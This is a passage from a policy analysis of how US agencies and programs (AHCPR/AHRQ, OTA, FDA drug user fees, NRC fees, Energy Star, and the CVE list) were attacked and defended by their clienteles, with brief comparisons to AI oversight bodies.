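The surgeons knew what the operation paid, so they could see at once what they might lose, and they already had a society, a journal and a committee. The people who stood to gain were harder to find, as is usually the case when costs fall on a few and benefits spread widely. A patient who avoids a useless operation rarely learns that another doctor would have recommended it. Insurers and Medicare would save money only after doctors changed what they did, which happened slowly. In 1995 GAO, the audit office of Congress, testified that primary care physicians were not widely using AHCPR's earliest guidelines.

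Users of a finished finding also have little reason to defend the agency that produced it. Florida's health administration based its back pain guideline largely on the federal one, and AHCPR reported that the state expected to save nearly $100 million. Florida could have kept those savings even if Congress had closed the agency the next day. Opponents of a research agency can campaign against a published document, but its defenders have to care about findings that do not exist yet, perhaps on subjects that nobody has chosen.

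Organized groups sometimes change their minds. In 1993 three ophthalmology organizations attacked an AHCPR study of cataract surgery, but the Health Affairs history reports that they stopped once they found a use for its data. The results helped them discredit a GAO study that had alleged widespread inappropriate surgery and get a consulting firm to withdraw a guideline that some insurers were using to refuse payment. Unlike the spine surgeons, who expected the agency's evidence to reduce their income, the ophthalmologists gained income from it.

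Lost income does not always lead to a campaign, either. The three former members of Congress said AHCPR's work had helped cause a drop of nearly a third in one common prostate operation, which saved Medicare an estimated $60 million a year. That presumably cost urologists money, but spine surgeons were the ones who attacked the agency's budget. The spine surgeons were also lucky that the guideline came out a month after Republicans won the House.

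### What AHCPR's defenders saved

The new majority had its own reasons to cut AHCPR. Brownlee writes that the agency was on a House Budget Committee list of 140 programs to eliminate. Surgeons had presumably not objected to most of those programs, so AHCPR might have been listed even without their opposition. The Health Affairs history suggests that House Republicans were already inclined to think badly of the agency. The surgeons gave them a specific complaint, that its research was unsound, along with letters from constituents.

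In June 1995, Pink Sheet's *FDA's FY 1996 spending bill passes unamended by House panel* reported that the congressional budget plan assumed AHCPR would be eliminated. According to slides from the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, the House spending bill for 1996 then gave the agency nothing, and the Senate restored the money after intense lobbying by professional societies. AHCPR's *Appropriation History Table* shows that its funding fell 21 percent, from $159.4 million in 1995 to $125.2 million in 1996, not by half as the magazine Managed Care wrote in 1999. President Clinton had asked for $193.5 million.

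Some of the agency's defenders had a stake in its survival. Researchers depended on its grants. One recalled in The Incidental Economist preparing to move abroad with a two-month-old baby while Congress discussed abolishing the agency, whose fellowship was the family's only income. Health insurers could use public evidence to decide what to pay for, and Willis Gradison, one of the three former members of Congress who wrote the article defending the agency, was by then president of the insurers' national association. These groups were probably less angry than the spine surgeons, but they were more numerous and disagreed with each other about much else, which made it hard to dismiss them as a single interest.

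They won again in June 1996, when a House subcommittee cut $19 million from the agency's next budget and put it back the same night. The agency's administrator, Gaus (1996), attributed the reversal to "broad-based support from the health care industry." For 1997 Congress appropriated $143.5 million, almost exactly what the president had requested.

By then the agency had given up the work that caused the trouble. In April 1996 it announced that it would stop developing clinical guidelines and would instead supply evidence to private groups that wanted to write their own. The Kaiser Permanente slides attribute the decision to intimidation. Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR Low Back Guideline Is Obsolete, Says Richard Deyo, MD* reports that Deyo, a physician who had worked on the back pain findings, also blamed the letter-writing campaign. The agency had other grounds for dropping the program,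 since GAO had heard complaints about the guidelines' timeliness and presentation. But in 1995 the agency had planned to answer those complaints by improving the guidelines, so the attack on its budget probably changed its mind.

AHCPR survived with most of its budget but lost part of its mandate. Arguably it also lost some independence, because researchers had seen what could happen to an agency whose findings threatened a profitable surgery. The US AI institute likewise stayed open but later stopped its public assessments of models, so outsiders could learn less from it.

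The smaller mandate was easier to support. In 1999 Congress reauthorized the agency as the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), dropping "policy" from its name. The Health Affairs history describes the support as overwhelming. An official of the insurers' association told Managed Care that the association had been "very supportive of the agency." AHRQ received $205 million for 2000, and by 2002 it had 282 staff and $298.7 million, nearly double its 1995 budget, not adjusted for inflation. Its supporters might have rebuilt the budget even if it had kept writing guidelines, but the recovery came only after it had stopped and doctors no longer had to worry about a federal document telling them when not to operate.

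### The Office of Technology Assessment

OTA was an agency of Congress, created by law in 1972, and in 1995 it had a budget of $22 million and around 200 staff, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. It had no grants to hand out and no treatments to question. It wrote nearly 750 assessments on subjects from energy and weapons to medicine and computers. Congressional committees requested the reports and received them at the same time as the public. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, set OTA's policies, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996).

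OTA had an advantage over other agencies that follow Wildavsky's advice to serve a clientele. They must hope that their clients can influence Congress, while OTA's clients were Congress itself. But in November 1994 Republicans won both chambers, and the Democratic chairs lost their committees. Some of the Republicans who replaced them had also requested OTA reports, but defending the office would have meant opposing their own leaders. An agency whose clients are all officeholders can lose much of its support in one election. AHCPR was also valued by insurers and medical societies, which the election did not remove.

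In the spending law for fiscal 1996, Congress gave OTA only enough money to close. The Republican leadership had promised to reduce the legislative branch's own staff, and closing a whole office was a visible way to do so. The saving was small, but members who intended to cut other people's programs could point out that they had started with their own. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written before the closure, reports the Senate Republican Policy Committee's argument that the Congressional Research Service, which answers questions for members and committees, could probably take over many of OTA's duties.

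This pledge probably best explains why Congress wanted to close something. It explains less well why Congress chose OTA, since it could have cut the same $22 million from its larger support agencies. The pledge did not apply to AHCPR, which belonged to the executive branch, so comparing the two agencies does not isolate the effect of outside defenders.

Some Republicans also distrusted OTA. House Republicans called it wasteful and hostile to their interests, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment*. The evenly divided board should have protected it from that charge. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* notes that the criticisms of 1995 closely resembled worries voiced around 1970, before the office existed. If so, OTA's reports cannot have been the only cause of the criticisms.

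Another common complaint was that OTA's reports took too long to help committees facing a vote. GAO heard complaints about timeliness at AHCPR as well, but that agency survived. Slowness probably did OTA more harm because it had no other service to offer, and committees that lost it could still turn to the Congressional Research Service. AHCPR also gave grants to universities, which would lose money if it closed, whatever they thought of its guidelines.

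People who valued OTA's reports were not in a strong position to help it. Anyone could read the reports for free, and the old ones stayed available after the office closed. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* observed that a report occasionally had a clear effect in Congress. Otherwise, OTA's supporters had to argue that Congress would have made worse decisions without it, and it is hard to name anyone harmed by a worse decision.

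Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so reviving OTA would take only an appropriation, which advocates have repeatedly requested. The Center for Study of Responsive Law, which campaigns for the office, says the immediate benefits would go to legislators and then to the public. That may be true, but it does not identify an organized group that would fight for the office. Critics answer that GAO and the Congressional Research Service already do the work.

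GAO has gradually taken on more technology assessment. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent 2020) counts 16 technology assessments by GAO from 2002 to 2019, or about one a year, while OTA had averaged more than 30 a year. In 2019 GAO opened a larger science and technology office at the direction of Congress, with plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140. Congress had also ordered a study of its need for technical advice. The National Academy of Public Administration carried it out and recommended strengthening the existing agencies and adding a small office for a science adviser. The Congressional Research Service notes that the academy did not evaluate bringing back OTA because Congress had already been building up GAO. Part of OTA's function thus survives in an agency with other work and other supporters, which makes it harder to argue for restoring OTA.

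### The second attack on AHRQ

In 2025 AHRQ faced a different opponent, its own department, which announced on March 27 that it would merge the agency with a planning office into a new Office of Strategy. Clinical associations, philanthropies and patient groups objected to the department's wider reorganization, according to *Clinical, Consumer Groups Alarmed by HHS Reorganization, Downsizing* (Healthcare Innovation, 2025). In April the department fired nearly all the staff who managed outside grants. The agency had 298 employees in fiscal 2024 and 103 by December 2025, according to federal personnel data in *Ranked* (Becker's Hospital Review).

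No profession seems to have asked for this. *What is Happening at AHRQ?* (2026), by FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies, reports that Republicans had long argued that AHRQ duplicated other research agencies, and that the Trump administration said the agency's work did not match the president's health priorities. AHRQ had ended its quarrel with surgeons by giving up guidelines in 1996, but that could not protect it from officials who had no income at stake.

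The agency's defenders were better organized than in 1995. AcademyHealth, the professional association for health services researchers, leads a coalition called Friends of AHRQ with more than 650 member organizations, including hospitals, universities, nurses and patient advocates. More than 260 organizations signed a letter asking Congress for full funding, according to AcademyHealth's *AHRQ Is Being Dismantled*. The administration had proposed a 35 percent cut for 2026, but Congress cut the agency's budget by about 7 percent, to roughly $345 million. It also refused to move the agency's programs elsewhere and required the department to provide enough staff.

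The department then left most of the money unspent. By late July 2026, AHRQ had spent less than $15 million on grants that year, according to *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency* (Allen, 2026). Boyle (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, counted 393 new awards in fiscal 2024, seven in 2025 and none in 2026. He wrote that the agency had also ended at least 150 existing grants worth $229 million.

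In 1995 the threat came from the House, so the defenders needed to persuade the Senate. In 2026 they persuaded Congress to keep AHRQ's budget, but the agency could do very little with the money because the executive branch controlled its staff and payments.

The defenders were less able to protect independence. AHRQ supports the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel whose advice insurers use to decide which screenings and other preventive care to cover. The panel did not meet between March 2025 and the summer of 2026, and in May 2026 the administration dismissed its chair and vice chair. AcademyHealth's *Senate Appropriations Bill Supports AHRQ and USPSTF* (2026) cites reports that newly appointed members received ethics waivers despite significant financial interests.

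A society of internists sued over the unspent money, and two House Democrats worked with AcademyHealth to request a GAO investigation. In October 2026, GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* concluded that the department had broken the Impoundment Control Act by holding back funds for fiscal 2025. That 1974 law restricts a president's power to withhold appropriated money. In November a Senate committee proposed about $330 million for AHRQ in 2027 and told it to keep a working grant program, but AcademyHealth points out that much of this guidance is not binding. AHRQ has lost all its grant managers.

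## Drug companies' fees and the US drug regulator

The 2025 reorganization that eliminated AHRQ's grant managers also cut about 3,500 jobs at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which belongs to the same department. FDA decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Unlike AHRQ, it had an industry with a financial reason to defend it, even though it can reject that industry's products. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay for most of FDA's work on new medicines, and they lose sales when that work slows down. Every five years they also help decide what the agency promises in return for the fees.

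Drug reviews were slow before 1992 mainly because the FDA had too few reviewers, according to BioSpace's *Threat to FDA User Fees Program Could Set US Back 35 Years*. Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more, rather than using taxpayers' money, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines for its decisions. Groups for people with serious diseases also wanted faster decisions, so the bargain had support outside the industry.

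### How the fee system works

A company pays an application fee when it asks FDA to approve a drug. It pays the full fee if approval depends on clinical data about safety or effectiveness, and half if not. After approval it pays a program fee every year for each product, and each strength of a pill counts as a separate product. A formula in the law sets the total that the fees should raise. FDA divides this total among the payers, with 80 percent coming from program fees and 20 percent from application fees. Approving one more drug therefore brings FDA almost no extra money and mainly lowers everyone's rate the following year.

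The law is also meant to stop Congress from replacing taxpayers' money with the companies' fees. FDA may collect and spend the fees only if its general appropriation and its spending of taxpayers' money on drug reviews are both at least as large as in 1997, adjusted for inflation. Congress must also state the fee amount in each year's spending law.

In exchange, FDA commits to performance goals. The best known is to decide on 90 percent of ordinary applications within ten months. The deadline for drugs that offer a major advance is six months. FDA and the industry negotiate the goals and write them into a commitment letter, which goes to Congress. The authority to charge fees expires after five years unless Congress renews it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024), Congress has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged.

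Suppose a company applies in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, for approval of a pill that it has tested on patients. At the rates in FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, it pays $4,600,753 with the application. If FDA approves the pill and the company sells it in three strengths, the company owes three program fees of $416,857, or $1,250,571 a year. For eight strengths it would owe $2,084,285 a year, because the law caps program fees at five per application. Over ten years at these rates, fees for the three-strength pill would total about $17.1 million. If the pill brings in $500 million a year, sales cover the application fee in less than four days, and if the review ends a month sooner, the company gets about $42 million in sales a month earlier.

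A small company can get a waiver of the fee for its first application, and most drugs for rare diseases are exempt from the application fee. In fiscal 2025, about 43 percent of applications, counted in full-fee equivalents, carried no fee.

Drug companies' fees covered 7 percent of the program's costs in 1993 and 77 percent in fiscal 2025, or $1.360 billion out of $1.759 billion, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*. FDA collected more from drug companies in fiscal 2025 than in the program's first ten years combined. Congress has also widened what the fees may pay for. At first they could pay only for work done between a company's application and FDA's decision, but they can now also pay for advice during drug development and the monitoring of side effects after approval.

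### What faster reviews were worth

Average review time fell from about two and a half years to ten months, according to the Alliance for Patient Access's *FDA User Fee Programs* (2025). The group campaigns for access to treatment, and its comparison does not show how much of the change would have happened without the fees. But the purpose of the law was to hire reviewers, and the drug center's staff grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

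Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, compared the program's benefits and harm in years of life. They estimated what earlier sales were worth to companies and patients, and converted that value into the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years saved. For the harm, they estimated the life-years lost to drugs that companies submitted in the program's first ten years and later withdrew for safety reasons. Their extreme upper limit was about 56,000, less than a third of the lowest estimate of the benefit.

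This favorable result depends on how the study counts benefits and harms. The study calculated the life-years saved by converting money, not by observing patients who lived longer. It counts harm only from drugs that left the market, although a drug can injure people for years and stay on sale with a stronger warning. *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, NBER's summary of the study, says that no drug would win approval on evidence as poor as the evidence about FDA's own policies.

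The companies' gain, which Philipson and colleagues put at $11 billion to $13 billion, is easier to believe. Companies paid about $1 billion in fees over the first ten years. If the two figures cover roughly the same period, the companies gained more than ten times what they paid.

### Approvals just before the deadline

Faster decisions could also be worse. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, says that the fees do not change any safety standard. That is legally correct, but a reviewer who runs out of time may apply the same standard less carefully.

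Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in a March 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs that it approved at other times. Fourteen percent of the drugs approved close to a deadline later received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug label, or left the market because they were unsafe, compared with 3 percent of the others.

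FDA disputed the study's data within days. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the agency could not reproduce the numbers, and that an FDA official said most new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. The study put only 88 of 314 drugs in that group. The two sides thus disagreed about when FDA had approved the drugs, a more basic matter than a few warnings. Janet Woodcock, who directed drug evaluation, said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

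In July 2008 Carpenter published a correction. He admitted omitting four or five black box warnings and said the FDA's own records had missed many others. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new rates of problem drugs as 15 percent of the 88 approved near a deadline and 5 percent of the 226 others, or about 13 drugs against 11. At the second group's rate, the first would have had four or five problem drugs, so the finding depends on about nine drugs, and a handful of errors could change it a great deal.

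A larger follow-up separates the effect on timing from the effect on safety. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) first examines 1,034 drugs that FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, it estimates the chance that FDA would approve a drug still under review. After 1992, for the most urgent drugs, this chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. No such peak existed before the law. For ordinary drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month until the deadline moved to ten months in 1997, after which a new peak appeared in the tenth. Little except the deadline could plausibly explain this shift.

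Carpenter and colleagues studied the safety of 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Drugs that FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. Because difficult drugs may take longer to review, the researchers also compared these drugs with others that FDA had approved after a similar wait before deadlines existed, and the result held.

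It did not convince the agency's economists. Clark Nardinelli of FDA, who had already answered the 2008 study, replied with Schick and Lanthier in *Time Enough for Safety*. They said the 2012 data contained clear errors and left out obvious differences between drugs. After they corrected the data and accounted for those differences, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. FDA had an interest in this result, but that does not make the corrections wrong. There is strong evidence that deadlines changed the timing of approvals, but whether they made drugs less safe is still in dispute.

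It is also unclear how much industry money contributes to this. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals also surge before informal deadlines, such as the end of a month or an important national holiday. Regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea made 18.64 percent of their drug approvals in December, more than twice the share that an even spread over the year would give. Drug companies did not negotiate these informal deadlines. A drug agency funded entirely by taxes might rush in the same way if Congress set it a deadline.

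Recent research has not settled whether faster reviews miss safety problems. In December 2025, Doernberg and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on how soon FDA had to act on safety problems after approving a drug. According to a summary in AJMC, a managed care journal, drugs reviewed for more than 400 days needed a first safety action in about a sixth of the time that other drugs did. This is the opposite of what one would expect if speed were the main danger, but drugs with worrying trial results probably take longer to review and also cause trouble earlier. A review by Robin Forrest and colleagues found only 15 empirical studies since 1990 of influences on FDA's approvals other than clinical evidence, according to RAPS (2026), a society of regulatory professionals.

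### Dependence, bargaining and renewal

Fees can influence an agency because it depends on the money, because the payers bargain over its goals, or because the law that allows the fees might lapse. The evidence for each is different, but people who say the FDA is captured by its fees often don't distinguish between them.

Critics doubt that FDA's scientists can be impartial when the industry pays their salaries. The design of the fees makes it unlikely that a company could use them to sway a decision. A company pays for its application before FDA decides, the money goes into a common pool, and FDA's total income hardly changes with any one decision. A company that is angry about a rejection must still pay fees on its other drugs while it keeps them on the market. Officials may still avoid offending an industry that covers three-quarters of their budget, but this would be very hard to measure.

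Even some critics of the industry accept that FDA depends on drug companies' fees. In *PDUFA VIII Statement of Dr. Amanda Berhaupt, Health Policy Director of NCHR*, Berhaupt (2025) told FDA that it needs the fees because its appropriations are too small for its work. She spoke for a research group that takes no money from makers of medical products.

Bargaining over goals is much easier to observe. At a negotiating session in March 2026, ten FDA officials met seven industry representatives, including people from Pfizer, Amgen, Vertex and Bayer (FDA, 2026). FDA's minutes of another session show the two sides proposing and accepting changes to the wording of individual passages. Consumer groups had separate meetings. In April 2026, FDA gave them an overview of the proposed agreement, which the companies had helped to write, and the groups raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency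 and access to data for independent researchers (FDA, 2026).

The agreements have also become longer. The one that took effect in fiscal 2023 filled 71 pages, which Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VII's Big Commitments* calls "goal inflation." Each goal may be reasonable, and many benefit patients as well as companies, but together they direct the agency's attention toward what companies thought to ask for. A missed deadline is visible at once and, according to Carpenter and colleagues, could put tens of millions of dollars for staff at risk, while a poor decision may take years to show. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this is capture only if it consistently moves decisions away from the public interest, and whether it does so is largely what the dispute over the safety data is about.

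Policy experts at Yale want to keep the fees but have suggested changing this part of the system. They wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that reform could give the public a larger role and restore trust, according to *Yale experts urge reforming* (Hayes, 2025).

The threat of non-renewal gives power mostly to Congress. If the fee law lapsed, FDA would lose the money for most of its drug reviewers and companies would wait longer for decisions, so neither can gain much by threatening the other with a lapse. Members of Congress can, because they treat the renewal as a bill that must pass and use it to make other changes to drug regulation. Companies and opponents of the industry can both try to have the changes they want added to the bill.

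The danger remains even when renewal is likely. In 2022 the president signed the renewal on September 30, the last day of the old law. FDA then had to plead with companies to pay their program fees as soon as possible, and avoided a financial crisis, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Collects 'Majority' Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea*.

The current law expires on September 30, 2027. FDA published the proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 in August 2026 and took public comments until October 16. It must send the final version to Congress by January 15, 2027, as Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* explains. The industry wants a quick renewal. RAPS's *PDUFA VIII* quotes the head of PhRMA, the association of large drug companies, urging Congress to move swiftly. BIO, a lead industry representative in the negotiations, supports the agreement.

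Most review deadlines would stay the same, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Proposes PDUFA VIII and GDUFA IV Changes*. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) lists a new provision for a discretionary one-time deadline extension. The extension could relieve some of the pressure that Carpenter and his colleagues described, depending on how often FDA uses it.

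The Trump administration has been less predictable than the industry. It had long been uneasy about user fees, but BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants 'America First' on the table* (2025) found that it had taken a practical approach to the talks. The article also predicted that the White House or Congress would use the renewal as a bargaining chip. Al-Faruque's *PDUFA VIII* (2026) reported that "America First" incentives in the fees were still a major subject in the spring of 2026. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, warned that a sprawling bill would invite fights over domestic production and the agency's mission.

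### What the fees protected in 2025

The staff cuts of 2025 removed nearly 20 percent of the FDA's workforce, according to ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). When the Department of Health and Human Services announced the cuts, it said they would not affect reviewers of drugs, devices or food.

In fiscal 2025, the fees paid $972 million in salaries and benefits for drug review staff, almost 6 percent more than the year before. Gingery (2026) also noted this increase in *US FDA Layoffs Did Not Curtail Some PDUFA Spending*. The hours worked in the program rose from the equivalent of 5,001 full-time employees to 5,153. The administration had little to gain by cutting these jobs. FDA may spend the fees only on drug review, so firing a reviewer whose salary came from fees would not have saved taxpayers anything.

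These figures probably make the year look better than it was. The layoffs came about halfway through it, and FDA counts approved leave as time worked, so the total may still include departing employees. FDA's main drug center shrank slightly, and by the end of the year it had filled one of the four reviewer positions it had created to handle a growing workload. Operating expenses paid from fees, which include outside contracts, fell by 34 percent, and unspent fees rose by $117 million to $414 million. AHRQ's defenders had also found that an agency can have money it cannot use, though FDA's program was in far better condition.

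The rule about appropriations was never close to taking effect:

| Fiscal 2025 | Legal minimum | Actual amount | Possible cut before FDA lost its fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's general appropriation for salaries and expenses | $1.594 billion | $3.522 billion | 55 percent |
| Taxpayers' money spent on drug review | $288 million | $399 million | 28 percent |

The minimums have risen with inflation since 1997 but don't account for the work Congress has given FDA since then. They would deter an attempt to make companies pay for everything, because falling below either minimum would cost FDA $1.4 billion in fees. They do little to prevent a large but ordinary cut, and they don't help food inspectors, whose salaries cannot legally be paid from drug fees.

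The fees also did not keep politics out of the agency. Finley (2026) argues in *Worst of Both Worlds* that FDA has to accept the industry's influence over approvals and still suffers from political dysfunction and hostility to science. Finley seems right about independence, because companies negotiate over staffing and deadlines, and the agreement does not restrict who may run FDA or require its leaders to follow its scientists' advice. But Finley is too pessimistic about the budget, since funding for drug reviewers' salaries fared better than funding for most of the department's work.

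### Nuclear licensing, where companies want a smaller bill

Companies that fund their regulator don't always defend it. Congress requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, to recover nearly all of its budget, apart from certain excluded activities, from the companies it regulates. The nuclear industry has spent years pressing for lower fees.

The difference comes largely from what the fees pay for. A drug company pays a fixed price for its application, however long FDA takes. The NRC bills applicants by the hour, at around $300, so a 50,000-hour review costs about $15 million, and every further question from the staff adds to the bill. Holders of existing licenses also pay an annual fee. Most of them operate old plants and rarely need approval for anything new, so they are mainly paying for inspections.

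When Congress cuts FDA's appropriation, drug companies pay the same fees as before and may get slower reviews. Nuclear companies, however, can save money by supporting a smaller regulator, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers less from its licensees when its budget is cut. A proposal to charge AI developers for oversight would create the same incentive if it tied the fees to the overseer's whole budget.

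Congress has mostly answered the complaints by limiting the fees. A law that took effect in 2019 capped the annual fee for operating reactors, and the ADVANCE Act of 2024 reduced the hourly rate for companies that apply to build advanced reactors. In May 2025 an executive order told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to enforce its deadlines by capping the hourly fees it can collect. Like FDA, the NRC may now lose money if it is late. But FDA agreed to its deadlines in return for more reviewers, while the executive order also told the NRC to reduce its staff.

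## Energy Star and the CVE list: users defend two voluntary programs in 2025

Energy Star, the US government's efficiency label for appliances and buildings, and the CVE list, a shared catalogue of software flaws, are voluntary programs. Taxpayers fund both, whereas drug companies and reactor owners pay for the agencies that regulate them. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to end Energy Star, and the contract behind the CVE list came within hours of lapsing. Users defended both programs, which are still running as of December 2026.

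### How companies came to depend on Energy Star

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started Energy Star in 1992, under President George H. W. Bush. The EPA and the Energy Department set efficiency thresholds for products such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and manufacturers may put the blue label on those that meet them. The program also certifies homes and other buildings, and it runs Portfolio Manager, a tool owners use to track their buildings' energy and water consumption.

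Shoppers cannot see how much electricity a refrigerator will use and have little reason to trust the manufacturer's figure, so a label they trust is worth money to the companies that earn it. According to Scientific American's *Shuttering of EPA’s Energy Star Program Would Affect Electric Bills*, 89 percent of American households recognized the label in a 2022 survey, and companies sell more than $100 billion of Energy Star products a year. Of the respondents who had knowingly bought one in the past year, 57 percent said the label had influenced them at least somewhat.

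The US Green Building Council, which promotes efficient buildings, says thousands of manufacturers, utilities and real estate companies have a stake in Energy Star. ASHRAE (2026), a society of heating and cooling engineers, and 29 other organizations wrote to Congress that builders put up some 320,000 Energy Star homes in 2024, equal to more than a fifth of all new housing starts. They added that more than 330,000 commercial buildings, with over a quarter of the country's commercial floor space, use Energy Star's Portfolio Manager.

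Utilities use the Energy Star label to decide which appliances qualify for a rebate, and Utility Dive describes the program as central to how states and localities regulate the efficiency of buildings. Suppose 100 utilities offer rebates on refrigerators and 50 companies make them. With a common label, each company qualifies a new model once, for a total of 50 applications. If every utility kept its own list, the companies might have to submit 5,000. Rebate programs and building rules that rely on the label are the kind of investment that Patashnik found behind lasting reforms.

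The large savings figures all come from the EPA. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites the agency's latest annual report, which estimated that the program saved 520 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity and $42 billion on utility bills in 2020. The dollar savings are about 1,300 times the program's 2024 budget of roughly $32 million. These estimates depend on what people would have bought without the label, since some manufacturers would have made efficient products anyway. Lee Zeldin, Trump's EPA administrator, told Congress in May 2025 that the agency was probably claiming "a heck of a lot more than they should." Michigan Public's *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it* (2026) reports that EPA staff had explained their method in five pages of technical notes, and that the agency's press secretary would not tell NPR whether Zeldin had looked into it.

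Even if the label caused only a tenth of the claimed savings, that tenth would be about 130 times the budget, though buyers may also have paid more for efficient products. The dispute matters less to manufacturers, who benefit as long as shoppers look for the label.

### The attempt to end Energy Star

Business groups began defending Energy Star before the administration announced anything. The law firm Bracewell (2025) reports that large trade associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote to Zeldin on March 20, 2025. Energy Star did not regulate the Chamber's members, unlike the environmental laws that had once revived the Chamber. On April 11, the Green Building Council sent a letter with more than a thousand signatories. KBB's *Administration Plans to Dismantle Energy Star Program* lists LG, Samsung and Miele among them.

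Despite the letters, a senior EPA official told employees on May 5 that Energy Star and other climate work not required by law was "being de-prioritized and eliminated," according to a recording described in The New York Times' *EPA Plans to Shut Down the Energy Star Program* (2025). The president's 2026 budget proposed no money for the division that ran Energy Star.

Zeldin said he would like a private organization to take over Energy Star. Diana Furchtgott-Roth of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that a company would supply the information if people found it useful, as Consumer Reports does for many products. This is plausible because private laboratories already do the testing, but a private label would have to become known to buyers and charge someone for its work. The Alliance to Save Energy warned in Michigan Public's *The Trump administration seeks to eliminate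 or privatize the Energy Star program* (2025) that fees could keep out small manufacturers. The National Association of Manufacturers reported that more than 30 business groups asked Congress not to let private efforts replace the program. Consumer Reports itself signed the 2026 letter asking Congress to fund the government's label.

The EPA meanwhile kept the program going. Shortly after announcing the program's end, the agency renewed four contracts with ICF, a consulting firm that helps run it, including one that lasts until September 2030. In November, *EPA Retreats From Plans To End The Energy Star Program* (Joselow and Friedman, 2025) reported that Zeldin was reconsidering after intense pressure from business leaders and Republicans in Congress. By then the House and Senate appropriations committees had both proposed continuing its funding, according to Building Design+Construction's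 *Strong bipartisan support in Congress for saving the Energy Star program* (2025).

In January 2026 Congress told the EPA to spend at least $33,024,000 on Energy Star that year. Previously the administration in office chose the amount, and CommercialSearch's *Energy Star to Gain $33M Lifeline From Congress for 2026* notes that Congress had never set a mandatory level. The spending package passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, but it funded several agencies, so the votes are weak evidence of members' views on Energy Star.

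### Funding without the old staff

The EPA had 16,155 employees at the start of 2025 and 12,448 by July. Energy Star lost many longtime staff through buyouts, early retirements and layoffs, and the agency would not tell NPR how many remained. The Green Building Council's Ben Evans said the losses had slowed certification of new products. Shoppers had little reason to notice, because stores still carried products the program had already approved.

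Less than six weeks after Trump signed the spending law, the EPA agreed to hand Energy Star to the Energy Department, which had lost about 11 percent of its workforce. The handover includes the trademark, partner agreements and databases. It is due to be completed in July 2027, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR* (2026). Either agency can leave the agreement with a year's notice. The House Appropriations Committee proposed about $33 million for the program for 2027, but the money would still go through the EPA, according to ASME's *Congress Considers Future of ENERGY STAR as DOE Transition Begins*.

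Most of the program's business defenders accepted its move to the Energy Department. The appliance makers' association welcomed it because the department already sets the minimum efficiency standards for appliances. BOMA, which represents building owners and managers, supported the transition plan and asked that service continue without interruption and that the old staff pass on their knowledge (BOMA 2026). The Green Building Council was more wary and wanted to know how the department would run and fund the program. In *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* (Freedman 2026), one supporter pointed to the department's record with a similar partnership, the Better Buildings Initiative.

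Companies' support also came with a condition. ASA's *ENERGY STAR Transition Plan Sets Twelve-Month Path from EPA to DOE* (2026), from a plumbing and heating suppliers' association, asks the government to keep the label voluntary and avoid "unnecessary regulatory expansion." Companies that defend Energy Star as a marketing asset may well oppose it if it becomes mandatory. The label is valuable only if some products fail to earn it, but each manufacturer wants its own products to pass. So far the public argument has been about money, staff and which agency is in charge, and it has not shown whether the program could resist pressure from its supporters to lower a threshold.

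### How security teams use the CVE list

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program, or CVE, has given publicly known software flaws standard identifiers since 1999. When a researcher finds a flaw in a web server, for example, the company that makes the server can assign the flaw a number and publish a short record. Another company then adds a test for the flaw to its scanning product. A hospital that runs the scanner sees the number in its results, and its security team uses the number to find the patch and check whether criminals are already exploiting the flaw.

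Without a shared CVE number, each company might use its own name for the same flaw. If 20 security companies did so, matching every pair of lists would take 190 translation tables. With CVE numbers, each company only has to match its own list to the common one, which takes 20 tables. To replace the program, thousands of organizations would have to change their products and habits and agree on the same replacement.

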